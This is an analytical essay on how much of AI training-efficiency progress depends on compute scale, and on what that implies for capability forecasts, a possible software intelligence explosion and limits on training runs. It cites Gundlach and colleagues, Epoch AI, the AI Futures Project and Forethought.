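The other large change that depended on scale was a correction to how developers balanced model size against training text. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at roughly the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

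With 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. DeepMind's fitted formula gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. (It favours even more text than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.)

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain without training any models. They assumed DeepMind's formula was correct, found the loss that Kaplan's split would produce, and worked out how much compute would reach the same loss with the best split. Their equation gives the following gains.

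| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The two rules give almost the same model at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so experiments at that scale couldn't have shown which was better. Byrnes suggests this is partly why the correction took until 2022. The mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and finding it required a series of expensive runs. Ho and colleagues had separately estimated a two- to fourfold gain for the leading models of the time, which agrees with the factor of 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023.

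### The total and its sensitivity

The Transformers in the experiments were already trained on plenty of text, so the 1,309-fold gain combines two changes. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain, and correcting the rule gives a further 3.7-fold gain. The other improvements multiply this by 2.6, with a factor of about 1.3 from the modern components and 2 from mixture-of-experts. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

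Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. The logarithm of 1,309 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360, so they attribute 88% of the progress to the two scale-dependent changes. The Transformer alone accounts for 72%.

The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. They suggest that the rest could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents. But the 22,000 figure is very uncertain. Compounded over ten years, the 2024 study's 95% interval for the halving time gives a range from about 300-fold to 100-million-fold, so 3,360 is consistent with it even if no innovations are missing.

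The extrapolation is very sensitive to the exponent α, which differs by 0.026 between the LSTM and the modern Transformer. If that gap were up to a quarter smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. Without holding any measured loss fixed, the range is 17 to 2.16 million, but those curves no longer match the experiments, so the narrower range is fairer. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress throughout the narrower range. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930.

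Small differences in exponents also matter for the improvements whose efficiency gains Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant. They call the exponents of the retro and modern Transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, nearly identical, but over seven orders of magnitude of compute, that difference would double the modern version's efficiency advantage.

Whatever the exact total, small models gained much less than large ones. By the same calculation, a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained about 160-fold by 2023. Using the first version's figures, Forethought found a 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP and a 21,400-fold gain for a developer whose budget grew with the trend. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold expected from ten years of Moore's Law. Whether algorithms have outpaced hardware in AI therefore depends on model size, much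 as it depends on input size for textbook problems.

### Progress relative to what?

Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate of efficiency gains depend on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't rise relative to ordinary Transformers, which use all their parts for every token, because the advantage over those stays at a factor of two.

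The modern Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.39, where C is compute. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the gain grows by 3.5^0.39, or about 1.63-fold, which is the 63% annual figure. Someone could therefore keep reporting 63% a year indefinitely by building larger copies of the same model. A forecaster who wants to know how quickly today's models will become cheaper to train should compare new methods with today's, because developers no longer use LSTMs for the largest models.

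The estimate of zero assumes that the advantage of mixture-of-experts is constant, but newer evidence suggests that it grows. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a formula in which the gain over ordinary Transformers rises with compute. The formula predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses 3.1% of its parameters at a time. A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* interprets another study as showing a threefold gain for networks that use an eighth of their parameters at a time and a sixfold gain for those that use 1/32. These networks also need three to six times as much text per active parameter as ordinary ones, so a comparison that gives both kinds the same amount understates the benefit.

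Using a sevenfold gain instead of the twofold one would raise the total to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share to 97%. But much of that improvement came after 2023, so Gundlach and colleagues leave out the newer designs.

It isn't clear how far scale dependence distorted the 2024 estimate. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that the data included models of many sizes from each period. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the statistics should have shown no progress. But compute and date rise together too closely for this check to be reliable. Ho and colleagues tried three versions of their equation with different kinds of scaling exponents, including ones that changed over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the version with a constant yearly gain, so the data don't show which version is right.

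### Small models and long extrapolations

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the lead author of the 2024 study, finds scale dependence plausible but doesn't want to rely too much on a single paper. The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the paper extends their curve by five orders of magnitude or more, over which the slope could change. Ho adds that the researchers had little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a graphics chip from 2017.

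Gundlach and colleagues reply that many of the innovations first appeared in papers with experiments only slightly larger than theirs. They also note that their Transformer's exponent of 0.093 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that a larger study found with the same tokenizer. That supports the Transformer's curve, but they found very little research on how LSTMs scale, so the LSTM's curve has no similar check.

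Tuning could change the result. The paper tested eight learning rates for each network at 11 sizes and fitted a rule for the sizes in between. It acknowledges that unknown "golden" settings might make LSTMs scale better, as happened with plain gradient descent, which researchers long thought unsuitable for Transformers. Researchers took years to find good settings for large Transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs.

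The LSTM also had only one layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but the best number of layers could well increase with compute. If so, the Transformer's 1,309-fold gain is measured against an enormous one-layer LSTM rather than the deeper one people would build with that much compute.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test with much larger models. It compares Transformers with the xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM that can process a whole passage at once during training, at budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. Throughout this range, the xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute. A fixed-size memory therefore does not prevent good scaling, but the xLSTM takes much of its layout from the Transformer, so the result is limited evidence about the LSTMs of 2012. The passages were also 8,192 tokens long, compared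 with 128 in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and attention takes much more compute on long passages.

Gundlach and colleagues also didn't measure the effect of different data, since they trained every model on the same collection of text. They argue that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but note that newer ones may matter more, as Patel and Han found. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments left out post-training too. Forethought thinks the gain from practice on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale, because a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with compute.

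Scale dependence can't explain all of the efficiency gains. Ho notes that models improved a good deal in the year before his February 2026 essay, even though training compute didn't grow much, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Gains that stay constant or shrink

Earlier studies mostly found that changes of method had little effect on the slope of the scaling curve, which shows how fast performance improves with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues, who in 2017 found no difference in slope between LSTMs and another recurrent network, or between two optimizers. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference among several translation models, including a hybrid of LSTM and Transformer. But both studies measured the benefit of more data, not more compute, and neither compared a pure LSTM with a Transformer. Droppo and Elibol made that comparison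 for speech models in 2021 and found a steeper slope for the Transformer.

Some efficiency gains shrink as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) tested ten optimizers, some of which were claimed to make training 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. When every optimizer was carefully tuned, the best ones were 1.4 times faster than AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times faster for models with 1.2 billion. Part of the claimed speedup came from comparing a well-tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned old one.

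Even that decline may depend on details of the method, and an improvement that seems to fade with scale may only need a small adjustment. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a variant that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed maintains a 20–30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, and that its lead grows with longer training.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large models, but suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. Without enough compute, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to confirm that they worked. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have found more improvements for small models instead. The history of LSTMs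 and Transformers can't rule this out, since it covers only a period in which compute grew.

### What a decisive experiment would cost

A larger version of the experiment could at least settle whether the two curves keep diverging. The fitted equation predicts that an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP would reach a loss of about 3.5. If the Transformer's advantage instead stayed at 14-fold, its value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM's loss would be about 3.2. A few runs would be enough to detect a difference that large.

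A reasonable experiment would train LSTMs, retro Transformers and modern Transformers at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, with five model sizes and three learning rates at each budget. This would take 180 runs and about 5 × 10²² FLOP in total. Beck and colleagues used six times as much compute for their 672 runs.

Byrnes quotes a price of $73 for three hours on eight H100 chips, or about $3 per chip-hour. At 40% of its top speed, which is typical of large training runs, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so each kind of Transformer would cost about $36,000. LSTMs use graphics chips inefficiently because they process tokens in order. If they ran eight times slower, they would cost about $285,000, bringing the total to roughly $360,000. Running everything on three text collections, to see whether the gain from better data also changes with scale, would cost about $1.1 million.

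## What the trends imply for forecasts of AI capability

Many AI forecasters multiply growth in training compute by software progress to get growth in effective compute. Growth in training compute comes from growth in spending, in computation per dollar and in the length of training runs. They then estimate how much effective compute a certain capability requires and when developers will have it, so any error in the rate of software progress shifts the predicted date.

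### Cotra's software assumption

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors. She estimated the compute needed to train a human-level AI from several biological comparisons, including the computing power of the human brain and the total computation in all animal brains throughout evolution. A weighted average of these estimates gave a median date of around 2050.

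Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her reasoning at length. She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image recognition, then assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers can test an image classifier directly against a benchmark but can't do that with an AI nobody has built yet. She estimated progress of about 30% a year, a halving time of 32 months.

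Later data from Epoch AI suggest that efficiency grew about threefold a year and training compute about 3.6-fold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's assumptions imply combined growth of only 3.6-fold a year. To see which error mattered more, suppose human-level AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute available in 2020.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
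|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only compute growth corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Only software progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Most of the difference comes from software progress. (Cotra's own date was later than the first row implies, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median to the early 2040s. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current expectations, but many current forecasters rely on the same figures, so the match is weak confirmation. The threefold rate is also uncertain. The 2024 study's interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, and using those two values changes the 12 years in the last row to 9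 and 15.

### GATE, AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

GATE, a 2025 model from Epoch AI, also starts from an estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI. It divides research and development into many tasks and assumes AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. The automated work and the compute available for experiments determine how fast software improves, and better software raises effective compute further. With its median settings, GATE gives 2034.

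*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, used METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. Its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), extends the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute would be enough to automate coding. In most of its simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards human-level AI.

The older model had put a "superhuman coder" in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it at the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the largest version of this change, five years, as follows:

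- Two years came from expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding. The old model had also overlooked diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the growth rate of efficiency forever.
- One year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- One year came from counting the compute needed for experiments, not just the researchers' labour.
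- One year came from other changes, mostly to the time-horizon trend.

The forecast dates soon moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their dates mainly because time horizons had been growing faster than they expected.

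Gundlach and colleagues object that *AI 2027* and GATE assume smooth gains in efficiency regardless of how much compute developers use. The objection is only partly fair to GATE, which includes compute for experiments. But Epoch AI's Anson Ho knows of no model of AI-driven research that includes larger training runs as a source of software progress. This omission matters little while compute grows at its usual rate, but it could cause a large error if that growth slows.

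### If compute growth slows

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If growth in training compute then slows to 1.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains don't depend on compute, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3).

Now suppose that all but 1.2-fold of the yearly efficiency gain comes from making training runs larger. The scale-dependent part is 3 ÷ 1.2, or 2.5-fold. If this part grows as a power of compute, the exponent γ must satisfy

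4^γ = 2.5, so γ ≈ 0.66

When compute grows only 1.5-fold, the scale-dependent gain is 1.5^0.66, or about 1.3-fold. Effective compute then grows 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2, or about 2.4-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Effective compute if the gains are independent | Effective compute if most gains depend on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12-fold | 12-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 5.5-fold |
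| 1.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| None | 3-fold | 1.2-fold |

The first row is the same in both cases, so data from a period of steady compute growth can't be used to tell which case is right. In the third row, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes less than five years if the gains are independent of scale and about eight years if they mostly depend on it.

An exponent of 0.66 is high. Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the modern Transformer give 0.39, which would account for only 1.7-fold of the threefold gain. With an exponent of 0.39, the slowdown would leave effective compute growing about 3.1-fold a year. But both columns assume that researchers keep finding the remaining improvements at the same rate, though they would probably have less compute for experiments.

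According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

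Training compute can grow faster than chip supply if runs get longer or if leading developers take a larger share of the chips, but neither can continue indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, training runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year and should reach about nine months by around 2027. Instead of starting a run longer than that, it is usually better to wait for newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

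Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies' compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, a combined share of 20% would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the total supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and continued fourfold growth would require that spending to more than double annually.

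The 2.5-fold rate in the table is therefore plausible for the next few years. If spending stopped growing, growth would eventually slow to the table's 1.5-fold rate, because computing per dollar improves about 1.49-fold a year. The total number of chips would still grow faster than that for a while, because companies would be adding each year's large purchases to a much smaller stock.

### Returns to research effort

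Software progress could also speed up without more chips. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that makes AI more efficient, and the more efficient systems then do more or better research.

Whether this process speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r. Doubling the cumulative research effort on AI software multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, so efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

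Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do in a month. Each doubling of total effort requires twice as much new research as the one before. If r = 1, the systems work twice as fast after each doubling, so every doubling takes the same time. If r = 2, they work four times as fast, and the next doubling takes half as long. If r = 0.5, they work only 1.4 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. The threshold for accelerating progress is therefore r = 1.

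To estimate r from past data, a researcher can compare how fast efficiency and total research effort have grown:

r = ln(yearly efficiency gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth in total effort)

According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson pointed out that these estimates assume that efficiency triples each year. Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, which would make r much higher. But if larger training runs produced part of the measured gain, research produced less of it, and r is lower. The table assumes, for illustration, that total research effort doubles every year.

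| Measured yearly gain | r if research produced all of it | r if research produced half of it | r if research produced only 1.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

("Half" means half of the logarithm, so that two equal factors multiply to the total.)

Going from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles r. Ho describes the increase as several-fold, which is more than this formula gives. Scale dependence can cancel the increase. Forethought argues that data shortages are unlikely to prevent an intelligence explosion, but agrees that scale dependence is a serious problem. If holding training compute constant would halve the speed of efficiency gains, it would also halve r, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

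Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before he studied the evidence, though he still gives about a 15% chance to efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a year. AI researchers might achieve this by finding many improvements that work at any scale, or a few that work extremely well at the current one. He suspects both are hard, because otherwise people would probably have found such improvements already. The gains from better data may also depend less on scale, so better training problems alone might be enough to cause an explosion.

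Another weakness is that r comes from training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently each one uses compute while working. The two kinds of efficiency needn't improve at the same rate.

Instead of using r in this way, the AI Futures Project concentrates on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, because faster coding stops helping once a company runs short of compute for experiments. In its median case, improvements in taste alone don't cause acceleration, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. The model also lets compute grow, so progress can continue even when the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

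### Shortages of compute and data

Even with r above 1, AI researchers might not have enough chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity of substitution lead to opposite forecasts about this limit. If the elasticity is 2.58, a million AI researchers could make up for limited compute by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is near zero, they would mostly wait for chips, and the explosion would stop early whatever the value of r.

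Barnett's finding that about half of 36 innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2 suggests that a fixed stock of chips would still allow plenty of research. However, the compute behind a published idea doesn't include the compute used to find out which ideas still work in large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If AI systems supply plenty of research labour, they might choose research that needs fewer large experiments, as Lifland expects.

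The evidence that data drove much of recent progress suggests that data could also limit future progress. Training data can't keep growing exponentially, and people can't easily write examples that teach an AI to outperform them. Forethought considers the slowing growth of data a minor problem for a software explosion, because software progress includes getting the same capability from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

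The second problem is more serious, and a lack of training material on new algorithms makes it worse. Today's models understand the Transformer because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs written by people. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few papers won't be enough for systems that need many examples to learn. An AI company would have to generate those examples or find a way for models to learn from fewer. Forethought calls this burden the "paradigm tax".

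Forethought expects these delays to slow an intelligence explosion without preventing acceleration. If successive steps that would have taken 10, 7 and 5 months each take 50% longer, they take 15, 10.5 and 7.5 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

This argument depends on the extra work being roughly the same proportion at every step. If good examples become harder to make as AI moves further beyond what people know, the later steps could stop getting shorter. Forethought gives reasons to expect AI to cope, but doesn't measure how the amount of extra work changes. It also accepts that data shortages could delay the start of the process. There is plenty of data on how to write code, but much less on how to choose a good research question.

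### Could old ideas produce a sudden jump?

Some methods that did badly in small experiments may work well with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms reduce performance at small scale but would improve it in larger models. If there are a number of such algorithms, growth in compute could make several of them worthwhile at about the same time.

A single idea of this kind wouldn't cause a jump if developers kept testing it. Suppose a new design's efficiency advantage over the Transformer grows roughly as the cube root of compute, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, but the new design only becomes more efficient above 10²³ FLOP. The two designs are equally efficient at that point, and with ten times the compute the new one is about twice as efficient. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would see efficiency improve by about 60% annually,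 which is fast but not sudden.

If everyone had dismissed the design after small tests and someone next tried it at 10²⁶ FLOP, the sudden gain would be nearly tenfold, equal to about two years of progress at a threefold yearly rate. Larger jumps would need several neglected ideas or one that improves even faster with scale.

The first reasoning models, released by OpenAI in September 2024, may be the closest recent example of an old idea becoming practical. Epoch AI suggests that someone could have thought of reasoning training when GPT-2 was current, but that it wouldn't have been worth doing on such a small model. Since the first reasoning models came out, the best scores on the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But developers also used much more compute for this training and for answering each question,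 which accounts for some of the faster rise.

The older cases suggest that some neglected algorithms can become useful on faster hardware, but usually only after further work. Gallager's error-correcting codes went unnoticed for at least a decade after computers were fast enough to show their value. To become practical, first-order methods for linear programming needed restarts, a change to the algorithm, as well as graphics chips. Coding agents can now adapt and test old methods with much less effort, so developers may run out of neglected methods sooner, and the gains may come in smaller steps.

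A jump is more likely if chips accumulate before anyone discovers how to use them well. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of its model, Kokotajlo suggests that if human-level AI takes a long time to arrive, later progress could be extremely fast. Companies would have vast amounts of compute by then, and the first successful methods would probably be inefficient, leaving a lot to improve.

### Limits on large training runs

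Suppose governments agree to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year at every scale, after five years developers could get 243 times as much effective compute from a run of the permitted size. To keep capabilities constant, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, not far above what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the rule would cover many more companies and be harder to enforce.

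If most of the gains depend on scale, the same limit on compute holds back effective compute much more. At the example's rate of 1.2-fold a year, effective compute rises only 2.5-fold in five years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from regulation, energy or chip supply, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' argument points the other way, because researchers who can't build larger models have more reason to look for improvements that help smaller ones.

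Lifting such a limit could be dangerous if chip supply had kept growing. Five years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would let companies train with about 100 times as much compute as before. If algorithmic gains are independent of scale, effective compute would jump by the same factor. If they grow with scale, with an exponent of 0.66, it would jump about 2,000-fold. Scale dependence also makes the limit more effective while it lasts.

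People who think the pace of discovery depends on hardware have reason to limit the total supply of chips, because a cap on only the largest runs leaves companies free to use their other chips for experiments. Such a cap might even speed up some research. In Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, the scarce resource is experiments close to the size of the largest models. If those models stop growing while the chip supply rises, companies can run more of these experiments each year.

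If better data produces most of the gains, a cap on training compute wouldn't address the main source of progress. Companies could still filter text, pay experts, write training problems, and use large models trained before the cap to teach smaller ones. A government that wanted to slow this progress would also have to consider who may use the strongest existing models to generate data.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead an international agreement to cap the size of training runs and prohibit certain kinds of AI research. Restricting research is much more important if efficiency gains don't depend on scale, but it is probably also harder to verify, because small experiments need few chips.

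Companies have so far taken smaller steps. In November 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a close race. If research continues during the delay and efficiency rises threefold a year, six weeks would make the eventual training run about 14% more efficient, which would recover a small part of the lost time. At 1.2-fold a year, the gain would be only 2%.

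Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In it, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing development could gain "an extra year or two".

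*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, not just the largest training runs. If most efficiency gains depend on scale, limiting training runs alone would slow development more than he assumes, but only while the limit was in place.
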